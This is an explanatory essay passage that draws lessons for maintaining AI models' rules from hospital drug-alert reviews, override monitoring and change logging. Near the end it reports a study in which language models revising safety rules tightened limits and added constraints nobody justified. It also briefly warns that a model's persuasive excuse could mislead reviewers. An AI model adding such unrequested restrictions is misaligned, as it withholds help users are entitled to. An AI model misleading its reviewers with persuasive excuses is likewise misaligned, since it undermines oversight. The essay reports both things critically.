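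Suppose a model that is allowed to depart from a rule recognises 80% of the cases where the rule is wrong, and wrongly departs from it in 3% of the others. If the rule is wrong half the time, as many drug alerts are, then over 100 cases this discretion prevents 40 mistakes and adds 1.5. If the rule is wrong only 2% of the time, discretion prevents 1.6 mistakes and adds 2.9, so it is worthwhile only if wrongly following the rule does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as wrongly breaking it.

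Doctors' freedom to override alerts is therefore a poor argument for giving models the same freedom, unless the model's rules are as unreliable as drug alerts. But developers can decide this separately for each rule. Claude's instruction to ignore irrelevant reminders gives it discretion where unnecessary reminders are common and ignoring one usually does little harm. For a rule that is nearly always right but very harmful when wrong, the airline could have the model pass the conversation to a member of staff, which limits the damage from wrongly following the rule or wrongly overriding it.

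Reasons are useful only if somebody checks them. The review that cites the study of 223 professionals also reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A model's well-written excuse could mislead a reviewer in the same way, so she should read the conversation first.

### Keeping the rules in working order

Some hospitals have organised regular reviews of their alerts. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville started a programme called Clickbusters in 2020, when its 419 alerts appeared about 488,000 times a week. McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe the programme's ten-step review process in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*. The volunteers checked an alert's logic, its history and how often clinicians accepted it, then looked at cases from the user's point of view and reviewed the medical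 evidence. They discussed changes with the people affected, tested them and monitored the results.

Volunteers in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's Clickbusters programme reviewed 84 alerts, changed 42 and switched off ten. The center's *Clickbusters program takes on EHR alert fatigue* (2020) mentions an alert that urged anaesthetists to counsel unconscious patients about their weight, and another that recommended referral to a programme that no longer existed. Weekly alerts fell by about 71,000, or 15%, but one unnecessary alert accounted for 57% of the drop. McCoy's group counted alerts and did not measure whether patients received better care.

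Reading override comments is an easier way to find faulty rules. Aaron's group ranked rules by how many of their comments contained words or punctuation that suggested annoyance, and 16 of the top 20 rules had a fault, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. The hospital group now sends its alert team all the comments every day and highlights those that suggest annoyance.

Comments don't reveal missing alerts, so hospitals also need to monitor how often each alert appears. Small changes take time to detect. The thyroid reminder should have appeared about 28 times a day, but if alerts were independent, that count would typically vary by about five, enough to hide a 10% drop. Over 30 days, the same drop would mean about 84 missing alerts, compared with typical variation of 29. Testing the rule on a test patient with a new amiodarone prescription could have exposed the fault sooner. Wright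 and colleagues recommend retesting existing rules after every related change or major upgrade.

| Hospital practice | Equivalent for a model's rules | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Retest old rules after each change | Rerun a fixed set of conversations after editing the prompt or changing the model | Very well, since the tests are cheap to repeat |
| Monitor how often each alert appears | Count how often the program selects each rule | Well for retrieved rules and reminders, but a rule in the system prompt is always present |
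| Read override comments | Read conversations where the model departed from a rule, and users' complaints | Partly, because a model that follows a bad rule may leave no complaint |
| Review and retire alerts | Give each rule an owner, a purpose and a review date | Well, and a developer can first test replies without the rule |
| Log every change | Keep every version of the prompt | Very well, since the prompt is text |

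The log is important because it can be hard to recover what a rule used to contain without a reliable one. When Wright's group investigated the lead test reminder, the official record showed no changes since 2006 and an automatic log was faulty, so they had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained.

A developer might want a language model to maintain its rules. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) gave several models the same simulation data and asked them to revise safety rules. The models tended to tighten limits and sometimes added constraints that the system's stated operating conditions did not justify. After several rounds of this, the airline's rule against discussing current weather might also forbid telling a passenger what to pack. Before accepting a revised rule, the airline should test it on questions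 that the old rule correctly allowed the model to answer.
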